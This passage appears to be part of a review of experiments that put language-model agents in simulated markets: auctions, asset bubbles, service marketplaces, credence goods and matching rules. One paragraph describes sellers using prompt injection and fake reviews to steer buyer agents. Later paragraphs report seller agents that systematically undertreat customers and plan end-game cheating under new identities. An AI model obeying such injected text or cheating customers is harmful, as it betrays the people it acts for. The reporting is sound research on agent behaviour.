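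Gode and Sunder used two kinds of program that chose prices at random. One could name any price, even one that meant a loss. The other followed a budget rule, so a buyer's program picked a price between zero and its valuation, and a seller's program picked one between its cost and an upper limit. Neither kind learned or tried to make a profit. With the budget rule, efficiency came close to 100 percent.

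Smith's cards help show why. Suppose that each program with a budget picks any allowed price with equal probability, and that the upper limit is $4.00. The $3.25 buyer then bids $2.00 or more 38 percent of the time, the $2.25 buyer 11 percent, and the $1.75 buyer never. Sellers with lower costs are likewise more likely to ask $2.00 or less. The programs that should trade are therefore the most likely to find a partner, even though they pick prices at random. Almost thirty years later, Sunder again concluded, in *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022), that a market's ability to produce surplus seems to lie in its rules and structure.

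The result depends on those rules more than it first seemed. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces Gode and Sunder's figures and traces them to a rule that earlier researchers had overlooked, under which the exchange cleared all standing quotes after each trade and every program picked a new price. This gives a program that picked a bad price many more chances to pick a better one. In the example above, the $2.25 buyer has an 11 percent chance of bidding at least $2.00 in one attempt, but a 69 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten. On a real exchange, a badly chosen quote stays in the book until its owner withdraws it.

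Random programs also do worse when one market feeds into another. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* describes later simulations by Sunder and others in which these programs traded in a series of connected markets and reached significantly lower efficiency than people usually do in comparable experiments. A dealer who buys in one market to sell in the next needs some idea of the price there, and a program that picks prices at random has none. The double auction can make up for a lack of intelligence in a simple market, but not fully when traders have to plan.

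### Programs against people

Markets where software trades alongside people are closer to real exchanges than markets of software alone. At IBM, Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) ran what they describe as the first double auctions with both people and software. Six programs and six people traded a single commodity for a fixed time, and half of them were buyers, according to Foresight Institute's *Software agents make better commodities traders*, which relays a New Scientist report.

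IBM's programs used two strategies. The first, Zero-Intelligence-Plus, keeps a target profit margin. It raises the target when recent trades suggest it could have made a larger profit, and lowers it when it loses trades to others. The second, by Gjerstad and Dickhaut, uses past quotes to estimate how likely other traders are to accept each price. Suppose a seller with a cost of $1.50 has an 80 percent chance of selling at $2.00 and a 50 percent chance at $2.25. The expected profits are $0.40 and $0.375, so the program asks for $2.00.

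The programs consistently earned significantly more than the people. This surprised Das and colleagues, because all-human groups and all-program groups had both come close to perfect efficiency in earlier experiments. Trades also kept taking place far from the equilibrium price, which hadn't happened in those earlier groups.

The programs' higher earnings don't mean that they created value. People on their own already collect nearly all of the possible surplus. If both groups had equally good cards, the programs must have earned more either by getting better prices at the people's expense or by making trades that the people missed.

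In *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, De Luca and Cliff (2011) repeated the contest with newer strategies than IBM's two, and the programs again did better than the people.

### Language models in Smith's market

Programs like IBM's choose prices by formula, whereas a language model has only its instructions to go on. Struski and colleagues filled all 22 places in Smith's market with copies of a single model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran ten separate five-round markets with each. The table gives the averages. The efficiency for people was calculated above from Smith's counts.

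| Traders | Trades in rounds 1 to 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 5, 5, 5, 7, 6 | $2.03 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 5.7, 5.7, 5.8, 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6 | 11.7 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.6, 3.9, 3.3, 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.8, 3.0, 2.2, 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 0.67 |

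Only GPT-5.4 mini behaved somewhat like the students. Its dispersion fell by more than half and its efficiency rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Gemini's efficiency started at 0.83, fell to 0.58 by the fourth round and then recovered a little, while GPT-5.4's ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. The smallest and least capable model produced the best market, which surprised Struski and colleagues. They warn that isolating the effect of model size would take a separate study.

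GPT-5.4's agents traded so little because they waited for better prices and ran out of time. Most quotes improved on the previous one by a single cent, and the agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. If the first bid and ask are $1.00 apart, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes 100 of the 300 turns in a round. At that pace a round has time for about three trades, and GPT-5.4 averaged between two and four.

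This explains Gemini less well. Its agents accepted offers when the gap still averaged about $0.50, but they made only slightly more than four trades in the last round. The best four trades in this market would yield an efficiency of 0.93, but Gemini reached only 0.72, so most of its loss came from the wrong agents trading. When agents accept a wide gap, whoever happens to get a turn can take an attractive offer before a buyer who values the good more. GPT-5.4 had both problems. Its 3.5 trades could have yielded an efficiency of at most 0.87, so it lost at least 0.13 from missing trades and another 0.20 from the wrong agents trading.

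The first offer in a market also influenced agents on the other side, although they could open with any price. In GPT-5.4's markets, the first agent to respond almost always opened with its own limit. A buyer with a valuation of $2.50 would bid $2.50, giving up all its profit before any bargaining.

GPT-5.4 mini bargained differently depending on its role. More than 90 percent of its sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, but nearly 40 percent of its buyers' improvements were larger than $0.25. Smith's cards are symmetric for buyers and sellers, so this difference must come from the model. Prices stayed above $2.00 in all five rounds, as expected if buyers concede faster. Over five trades at $2.13, buyers pay sellers $0.65 more than they would at $2.00. The efficiency measure doesn't capture this transfer, but anyone who used such an agent to shop would bear the loss.

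Struski and colleagues also compared the words in Gemini's written reasoning before small steps with those before it accepted an offer. The wording shifted from terms such as "maximize" and "increment" to terms such as "secure" and "waiting". This fits an agent that thinks first about profit and later about missing out, but the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the decision.

### How much the rules of the experiment explain

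Struski and colleagues changed only the model, so they didn't test whether different instructions, a different turn order or more time would help. All three models traded under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain why GPT-5.4 mini did so much better than GPT-5.4, but they could explain part of the gap between the models and the students.

Smith told his students to trade for no profit rather than not trade at all, while the agents were told only to maximize profit. Taken literally, this difference affects only the sixth trade, between the $2.00 buyer and the $2.00 seller, which adds nothing to the surplus. It may also have made the other agents less worried about ending the round without a trade. Smith also called for final bids and offers before he closed the market, which gave the students a second advantage. The agents knew that the number of orders in a round was limited,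 but their instructions didn't give the limit. An agent that doesn't know when the market will close has little reason to hurry, so announcing the limit would be an easy change to test.

A student could accept a good offer immediately, but an agent has to wait until the software picks it, which takes 22 turns on average at the start of a round. An agent gets about 14 turns of its own per round, so if it raises its bid by one cent each time, it can add only about 14 cents. Waiting for a turn therefore makes one-cent steps much less effective. But random programs with no sense of timing still came close to full efficiency, so a double auction can work without well-timed bids, provided that the traders sometimes name generous prices.

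**The number of rounds.** Smith's students also had five periods, so the comparison is fair in that respect. GPT-5.4 mini was still improving and might have come closer with more rounds. The other two models didn't improve steadily, so there is less reason to expect more rounds to help them much. But traders also learn from the trades they see, and Smith found that doubling the number of trades in a period helped about as much as running two periods. Over five rounds, GPT-5.4's agents saw about 15 trades, while Smith's students saw 28. Longer rounds might therefore help GPT-5.4 both by allowing more trades in each round and by giving its agents more prices to learn from. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds could produce more trades, but point out that a slow market loses surplus until it reaches equilibrium.

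The human figure of 3.5 is also only a rough benchmark, because it comes from one class of students. Across Smith's ten tests, dispersion in the last period ranged from 0.6 to 13.2. GPT-5.4 mini's 11.7 falls within that range, but only one test ended higher, and that test used different cards and ran for only three periods.

An earlier replication by Jia and Yuan (2024) also found that language models did not reach the equilibrium, but its exchange used a different rule, matching prices whenever a bid and an ask crossed. Slow convergence can be mistaken for collusion. Prices above the competitive level and one-cent undercutting, which some researchers take as signs of collusion, also appear here among agents that are only slow to agree.

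### Forecasts that push up the price

In Smith's market nobody could resell what they had bought, so other people's opinions couldn't change what a unit was worth to its buyer. Shares can be resold, so a buyer may pay more than a share is worth in the hope of selling it for even more. Smith's later experiments with assets that could be resold, published with Suchanek and Williams in 1988, produced bubbles, in which the price rose far above the asset's value and then crashed.

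Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested how language models behave in such a market. They recreated an experiment that Hommes and colleagues published in 2008, in which six people each advise a pension fund for 50 periods. The advisers don't trade. Each one forecasts the price, higher forecasts lead the funds to buy more, and the experimenter calculates the price as

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

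The 3 is the average dividend the asset pays per period, and the 1.05 comes from the 5 percent interest the funds could earn elsewhere. The asset is worth 60, because 60 in the bank also earns 3 per period. If all six advisers forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. If all six forecast 100, the price is 103/1.05 = 98.1, although the asset is still worth 60.

The advisers' pay rewards them for agreeing with each other. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and a forecast that is off by more than 7 earns nothing. If everyone keeps forecasting 100, each is off by only 1.9 and earns about 1,204. If one adviser forecasts 60, the correct value of the asset, while the other five forecast 100, the price is 91.7, so the lone adviser is off by almost 32 and earns nothing.

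The dividend pulls the price back toward 60 only weakly. If everyone forecasts 100 and then repeats the latest price, the gap between the price and 60 shrinks by a little less than 5 percent per period, from 40 to 38.1, 36.3 and 34.6. The price rises only if the advisers forecast further increases. If the gap grows by exactly 5 percent per period, everyone's forecast can come true, and economists call this a rational bubble. If it grows faster, Saxena and colleagues call the bubble speculative. The advisers didn't know the formula, and they found out that forecasts were capped at 1,000 only if they tried to go higher.

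Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, filling all six places in a market with the same model and running each market 6 to 20 times. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. The table shows results for the people, the five models that formed bubbles and three of the ten that did not.

| Advisers | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to halve |
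|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 17 | 100% | 608% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0% | 26% | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

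Qwen3-14B behaved most like the human participants, though its bubbles grew faster and burst more slowly than theirs. Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 in every period, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini stayed very close to 60. The other seven models formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

Saxena and colleagues think models of middling ability are the most prone to bubbles. In their account, a weak model can't spot an accelerating trend, a strong one works out that the asset is worth 60, and one in between continues the trend if it also makes bold forecasts. As support, they found that the bubbles disappeared when they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning. But o3, a strong reasoning model, formed a bubble in all six markets, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

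The published experiment may also have been familiar to the models. When Saxena and colleagues asked the models about it directly and searched their reasoning, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and both Gemini Flash models showed some sign of recognizing the experiment or its result. None showed knowledge of how high the human bubbles had gone. The researchers conclude that this familiarity doesn't drive their main results, because no model reproduced the human participants' behavior. That argument is weaker for the three models that stayed near 60 than for those that formed bubbles. All three showed some sign of recognition, and a model might forecast 60 because it recognizes a lesson about bubbles. It might behave differently in a real market, where nobody has published the answer.

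### Mixed markets and agents that adapt

Real markets will contain agents from several companies, so Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with six different models in each. In single-model markets, Qwen3-14B and Olmo 3 Think had always formed bubbles, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept prices near 60, and the other two had made biased forecasts without forming bubbles.

Bubbles formed in 52 percent of these markets, although only the random seed differed between them. The bubble came early in 30 percent of the markets, lasted throughout in 10 percent, and came after 25 fairly calm periods in 12 percent. Prices stayed close to 60 in another 30 percent, and the remaining 18 percent were unsteady but had no bubble. A calm start was therefore a poor predictor of later prices, and testing each model alone would not have predicted the result.

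If the two calm models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 655. It went well above that, so they must have changed their forecasts. To see how, Saxena and colleagues put one of them in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B and repeated this 15 times. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little and started to follow the trend.

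They followed it in different ways. GPT-5 mini first mixed its own estimate of the value with the trend and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini 3 Flash quickly began to predict what the other advisers would forecast and adjusted its own forecast to match. It earned 535.5 points per period, compared with 320.1 for GPT-5 mini.

Gemini's success made the bubbles rise and fall faster. They took 6.1 periods to peak and 5.9 to halve, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 when all six advisers were Qwen3-14B. With GPT-5 mini in the market, they took 9.2 periods to peak, so its caution slowed the rise. Each adviser supplies a sixth of the average forecast, so when Gemini raises its forecast from 60 to 600, the price rises by about 86. A forecast that follows the crowd is more accurate, but it also helps push the price toward the level the crowd expects.

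Saxena and colleagues describe Gemini as exploiting the other models. The word is too strong for this experiment, because the advisers earn points for accuracy and don't trade with each other. Gemini did not take its points from the other models, and the Qwen3-14B agents earned only slightly less with Gemini in the market than with GPT-5 mini (387.9 against 405.8). Finding out who loses when an agent rides a bubble requires a market in which agents buy and sell.

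### Trading shares with a known value

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) uses a market of that kind, based on the 1988 design. Twenty copies of one model each start with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trade for 20 periods after three practice rounds. Cash earns 5 percent interest per period. Each period, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and the experimenter buys it back for 14 at the end. The average dividend is 0.7, so a share is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, and the instructions tell the agents this. In each period the agents submit their orders at the same time, and the exchange picks the price at which the most shares change hands.

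Even when shown that a share was worth 14, some models traded at prices far from that value. The typical gap between price and value (the square root of the average squared gap) was 10.7 units for Llama 3.1 70B, 10.3 for GPT-4o mini, 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about 5 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six of the fourteen models stayed within about 0.6 of the share's value, and DeepSeek V3 was almost exact. Averaged over all models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back.

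The agents' forecasts help to explain the bubbles. After a period in which the price had risen by 10 percent, agents expected about 4 percent more growth over the next ten periods than they otherwise would have, although the shares' underlying value never changed. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than private investors do. People often expect prices to rise but don't buy, while a model that has just written down a forecast usually places the matching order. Ouyang and Sui also found that agents were more likely to sell shares that had risen in price than shares that had fallen, a well-known human habit.

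Agents often knew that the price was too high. They kept written notes from one round to the next, and Ouyang and Sui used another model to score these notes for twenty ways of thinking about markets. When the price was above 14, the notes were much more likely to describe buying an overpriced share to sell to someone else later. Explaining the share's value to such agents would not stop them from buying, since they had already decided to bet that others would buy it from them.

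Direct instructions did change the outcome. Without extra instructions, the price averaged 16.96. It rose to 22.28 when Ouyang and Sui told all the agents to follow price trends, and to 22.53 when they encouraged the belief that old rules no longer applied. It fell to 14.73 when they told the agents to rely on the value and not on recent prices. Of the twenty instructions meant to calm the market, only eight had a clear effect. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions in commercial trading agents. Every agent in the experiment received them, but in a real market an owner who left them out could profit from other people's more cautious agents, so a rule would need some way to check each agent's instructions.

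Bubbles in this market only move wealth between agents. Every share is worth the same to every agent, and the dividends and the final payment don't depend on the price. Apart from bonuses for accurate forecasts, the agents' total wealth at the end is therefore the same with or without a bubble, and agents who bought at 25 lost money to those who sold. Outside the laboratory, a bubble can also waste resources, for example when companies build things because their shares are overpriced, but neither experiment includes companies that invest.

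Earlier studies had found calmer markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models trade closer to an asset's value than people do and form smaller bubbles. Saxena and colleagues cite two more studies from 2025 with similar results. Muntoni found that older models produced fewer bubbles than people do, and Wang and colleagues found that newer reasoning models stick to the asset's value. The 2026 results mainly show how strongly these findings depend on the choice of models, rather than contradicting them. In Ouyang and Sui's market, for example, testing only DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B would have suggested that language models price shares almost perfectly.

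A model's results also depend on the type of market and the model's version. In the forecasting experiment, GPT-4o mini overpriced the asset by 26 percent on average but never formed a bubble. When it had to trade shares, however, it was the second-worst of fourteen models. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest pricing errors of all, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, kept the price within about 0.2 of the true value. A test of one version in one type of market is therefore weak evidence of how the next version will trade, or how the same version will trade in another type of market.

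## Simulated marketplaces in which agents buy and sell services

Every unit in Smith's market is the same, so a buyer only has to decide what to pay. Someone who wants a restaurant with live music, or a reliable builder, also has to find out which businesses meet that need. Agents should make this search easier, but customers can still end up with the wrong business. To test whether customers would get better services, researchers have built simulated marketplaces in which language models represent both customers and businesses.

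### How Magentic Marketplace works

Microsoft released one of these marketplaces as open-source software in 2025. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) filled it with 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features. For example, one wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

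The customer's agent searches the marketplace, which returns the names and short descriptions of businesses, ten to a page. It then asks the businesses it picks about dishes, prices and features. Each business has its own agent, which knows the menu, answers questions and can send an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent makes the purchase by paying for one of the proposals. At the start, the customer's agent doesn't know which businesses can meet the request, and the business's agent doesn't know how much the customer would pay.

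Bansal and colleagues calculate what each purchase is worth to the customer as

utility = V × F − P

where V is the value of getting everything on the list, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets the whole request and 0 if anything is missing. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music gains $12, and one who pays $9 at a restaurant without live music loses $9. The sum over all purchases is the consumer welfare.

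Consumer welfare differs from surplus because it leaves out what the businesses earn. A lower price therefore raises consumer welfare, but it only transfers money from the business to the customer. A meal at the wrong restaurant reduces surplus, because the customer misses out on $22 of value that nobody else receives.

### How close the agents came to the best outcome

Consumer welfare would be highest if every customer went to the cheapest business that met the whole request. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same experiments, puts that maximum at about $2,200 for the restaurants. When the marketplace gave each agent the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 came close to the maximum.

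The agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries. The leading models still did better than picking any business with the right items, or the cheapest one, without regard to features. As a group, they did not do better than picking at random among businesses with the right items and features. The agents were therefore good at questioning a few suitable businesses, but lost much of the value when choosing which businesses to question.

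When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 4 percent for GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but consumer welfare still fell from about $1,700 to $1,350. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests.

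Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses, receives poor proposals early and accepts one of them. In a separate test that supports this, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and seldom took the second or third. Each rate probably rests on about 15 choices, since nearly all are multiples of one fifteenth, but every model that managed to make purchases showed the same pattern. Taking the first proposal does no harm if the later ones are no better, so these rates alone don't show how much customers lose.

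But businesses would have a strong reason to answer quickly, because the first proposal was 10 to 30 times as likely to win as a later one. They might spend money on speed that helps customers little, like the trading firms that buy faster cables in the model by Budish and colleagues. As in a batch auction, a marketplace could try collecting proposals for a minute and then delivering them together.

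### Later tests of how agents choose

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of hotel bookings, gives some reason to think that this remedy would work. Kireyev showed 28 models two or three real New York hotels side by side and asked which one to book. Five small models chose the hotel listed first 88 to 100 percent of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, though some only weakly. Agents in Microsoft's marketplace may therefore have taken the first proposal because they stopped looking before they had anything to compare it with.

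The models that did compare the hotels weighed price against quality differently. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 paid an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini paid $393. At a typical price of $250, GPT-5.4 valued an extra point on the hotel's ten-point review score at $107 a night, while GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model in the same family, valued it at $500. If customers don't say how much quality matters to them, the hotel is chosen using the model's trade-off between price and quality rather than theirs.

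*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with Magentic Marketplace, tested newer models in nine simulated online shops. Each task has exactly one best product, for example the lightest laptop with the longest battery life under a certain price. The largest shop offers 2,112 products on 88 pages. When that shop presented its products neutrally, GPT-5.6 Sol, told to reason at length, bought the best one in 90 percent of attempts. A long list alone therefore no longer prevents a strong model from usually finding the best product. However, the agents in this study only browse a website and don't negotiate.

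When the shop promoted other products, the same model failed in all 50 attempts, stopping on the first page each time. In a smaller shop, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored place near the top. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it every time and bought it 48 times.

### Sellers that steer the buyer's agent

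Some businesses in Magentic Marketplace also tried to mislead agents with descriptions that included invented awards, fake reviews or warnings that competitors caused food poisoning. Others used prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the agent, such as an order to always choose this restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored virtually all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected only by the most aggressive injection. Injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the cheating business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

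Milder claims can cost customers money too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two equally good products and added a sentence to the description of one, for example that over 10,000 customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six such sentences led the model to choose the product at least 95 percent of the time, but the price increase needed to offset the sentence ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. With the strongest sentence, an agent would pay up to about $121 for headphones when an equally good pair cost $100. If the claim is true, some of this premium may be reasonable, since popular products are often good. Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of tests only on GPT-4o, an older model.

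Shops also influence agents through labels and layout. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that agents favored products tagged "Overall Pick" and avoided those tagged "Sponsored". But sponsored products may also get a better position on the page, and Li and colleagues found that sponsored placement was the most harmful of the eight steering methods they tested. When all eight were used together, the share of purchases that were the best choice fell from 78.6 to 17.3 percent across five model families.

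Newer models resist steering better. With little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product when the general shop steered them, while GPT-5.5 did so in 12 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 52 percent. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90 percent. GPT-4.1 had resisted fake awards in Microsoft's marketplace, so an agent that resists false claims can still be misled by the order in which a shop presents true ones.

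Li and colleagues also wrote a procedure that makes the agent establish what the customer wants before it browses and check its decision before it buys. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0 to 80 percent in the largest shop, but a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4 percent on the standard tasks. Choosing the second-best product scores the same as choosing a bad one, and the shops never promoted the best product. The fall in the scores therefore shows how easily a shop can steer an agent, but not how much money the customer loses.

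### Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge what they needed or received. Few customers can tell whether their car needed a new gearbox, for example, and the same problem arises with many other repairs, medical treatments and kinds of financial advice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gave copies of GPT-5.1 the roles in a standard experiment on such services.

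Four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A major treatment costs the seller $6 and fixes both kinds, while a minor treatment costs $2 and fixes only the small kind. A fixed problem is worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who chooses no seller gets $1.60. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and a customer who chooses a seller has to accept the treatment and the bill. Honest treatment creates an average surplus of $10 − $4 = $6 per customer. If the sellers always give the minor treatment, the average surplus is $5 − $2 = $3.

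In markets that ran only once, with no rules against cheating and no stated goal, sellers asked an average of $8 for the major treatment but planned to give everyone the minor one. A customer who accepted would gain $2 half the time and lose $8 half the time, an average loss of $3. The customers all rightly stayed away, so no trade took place. Customers did buy when a liability rule forced sellers to fix every problem, or when sellers were instructed to maximize the two sides' total payoff.

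Repeating the game for 16 rounds with the same agents also brought customers back, and most took part. Sellers cut their prices but kept cheating. In the market with no rules and anonymous sellers, they planned the minor treatment for 99.8 percent of big problems, compared with 73 percent among people in an earlier experiment. Customers mostly looked at the price and ignored what a seller stood to gain by cheating.

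The table shows the efficiency of the repeated markets, which is their gain compared with everyone staying away, divided by the largest possible gain.

| Market | People | Agents with no stated goal | The same, if half the problems were small | Agents told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, sellers anonymous | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| No rules, sellers identifiable | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
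| Treatment visible, sellers anonymous | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Treatment visible, sellers identifiable | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

Erlei and Meub list lower figures for people, from 0.13 to 0.46. But only the human sellers received $1.60 for each round without a customer; the software sellers received nothing for those rounds. The table leaves out these payments to put both groups on the same scale.

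The agents' figures also need correcting, because their sellers almost always gave the minor treatment and so fixed almost only small problems. The customers' incomes imply that about 63 percent of problems were small in the first market, 73 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third, although the design calls for half. The fourth column estimates efficiency with an even split. By this estimate, agents with no stated goal do about as well as people when there are no rules, and worse than people when customers can see which treatment they received. The gain from repetition remains, since the same agents created no surplus in the one-shot market without rules.

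Instructing sellers to be fair helped much more than any of these rules and nearly eliminated undertreatment. But in the first market the fair sellers made no profit on average, so a real business would have little reason to use such an agent.

Trade was also more concentrated among agents than among people. In the market with no rules and anonymous sellers, sellers with at least one customer had three on average, compared with 1.5 when people traded. Agents that all compare prices in the same way tend to choose the same seller. That keeps prices low for now, but neglected sellers couldn't go out of business in the experiment. If they could, the remaining sellers might charge more.

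Reputation may not keep sellers honest either. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined what seller agents intended to do in a market that relied on reputation alone. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad review would no longer matter, and 63 percent showed signs of planning to return under a new identity. Sellers may not act on these plans.

### Haggling compared with rules that reward honesty

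Under some matching rules, such as deferred acceptance, a job seeker can't get a better job by submitting a false ranking of employers. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models do better under such rules than when they negotiate. Copies of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash represented five job seekers and five employers, or in other versions students and schools, or parents and nurseries. They either exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds or submitted rankings to a matching algorithm.

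Deferred acceptance produced a stable result at least 86 percent of the time in every setting. Negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so more than 60 percent of the time. Agents that chose their own partners did better, reaching 99 or 100 percent in a few settings, but mostly stayed below 70 percent. The results were similar for efficiency, meaning that no applicant could do better without making another worse off. A lottery in which applicants take turns choosing from the places left did best and was efficient at least 99 percent of the time. Negotiation with random partners was efficient at most 46 percent of the time.

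The agents were also more likely than people to submit their true rankings under deferred acceptance: 95 percent did so, compared with about 55 percent of people in a similar experiment. People tend to distrust or misunderstand the rule. The agents sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither, so they may have been recalling textbooks and might do less well under an unfamiliar rule.

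The agents were less reliable under the more complicated top trading cycles method, in which applicants in effect swap their priority at one school for a place at another. Honesty is the best strategy there too, but Gemini's agents generally told the truth only 70 to 90 percent of the time. Under the older Boston method, which can reward a false ranking, many agents lied and often gained from it.

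Honesty explains only part of the algorithms' advantage over negotiation, because the algorithms also do the coordinating that negotiators have to do by message. The credence experiment suggests that the agents, which did well when they only had to report their own wishes honestly, do badly when they have to work out what someone else has an incentive to do. When customers can see the treatment, a seller can prove its good faith by charging $3 for the minor treatment and $7 for the major one. Both prices include the same markup, so cheating earns nothing extra. In the repeated markets, GPT-5.1's sellers didn't use these prices to signal honesty, and its customers didn't look for them.

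Agents that negotiate prices rarely fail to reach a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bought stock from simulated suppliers, and only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without one. On a scale where accepting the opening quote scores 0.50, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81, and none got a supplier to sell at cost. These lower prices mostly transfer money from suppliers to buyers rather than create new value.

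A selling agent can contact more than one buyer and still choose the wrong one. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a model selling a good contacted 2.4 buyers on average, but only 57 percent of its deals were with the top buyer. After training, it contacted 2.5 buyers on average, and 99.5 percent of its deals were with the top buyer. Training also raised the share of cases that ended in a deal from 36 to 83 percent. Bargaining can therefore improve without a change in market rules. In double auctions, however, Struski and colleagues found that agents converged slowly or not at all, even though the rules work well for people.

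Matching algorithms aren't a direct replacement for negotiating over services. Those in the experiment don't set prices and need a complete ranking from every applicant, so they are better suited to assigning school places than to selling restaurant meals.

### What invented customers and businesses leave out

The customers in Magentic Marketplace want exactly what their requests describe, and Bansal and colleagues built several businesses around each request. Their experiments can therefore measure how often an agent misses a good match, but not how often a good match exists. The score also leaves out problems a customer would discover only later, such as a restaurant being too noisy, although avoiding such surprises is much of what people want from a good recommendation.

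The businesses don't learn from one sale to the next, whereas real ones would change their prices once agents became common. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) includes this response in a simulated car rental market with six sellers. Half of the renters get an assistant, which can cancel an unwanted extra that the seller has added in advance. The assistants cut spending by $13.70 per renter per day when sellers couldn't react. Once sellers could, they raised daily rates and lowered fees, and the saving shrank to $8.70.

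About $5.00 of that came from lower bills, largely a transfer from the sellers. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have had no car and paid for taxis, so it includes trades that would not have happened without the assistant. A forecast based on fixed rules had predicted that people without an assistant would pay $3.60 a day more. In the simulation their spending rose by only $0.40, too little to distinguish from zero.

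But the renters behaved in ways that real people don't. They read the fine print on 82.5 percent of days, while studies that track real shoppers find that 0.1 to 1 percent open a license agreement. Without an assistant, they failed to book a car on one day in six. If real travelers almost always manage to book, the $3.70 would mostly disappear. But assistants could save real travelers more than they saved the simulated renters if real travelers never notice the extra charge. Sellers would then have more lost income to recover from everyone else.

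Magentic Marketplace compares its agents with simple rules, such as choosing at random among restaurants with the right menu, rather than with people who search for themselves. Beating a random choice shows little about whether an agent would help someone who would otherwise ask a friend or read reviews. Testing whether agents find better services than people do would require real customers with their own wishes and money. Trials such as Anthropic's Project Deal come closer to that.

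## Simulations in which trading algorithms learn to collude or manipulate prices

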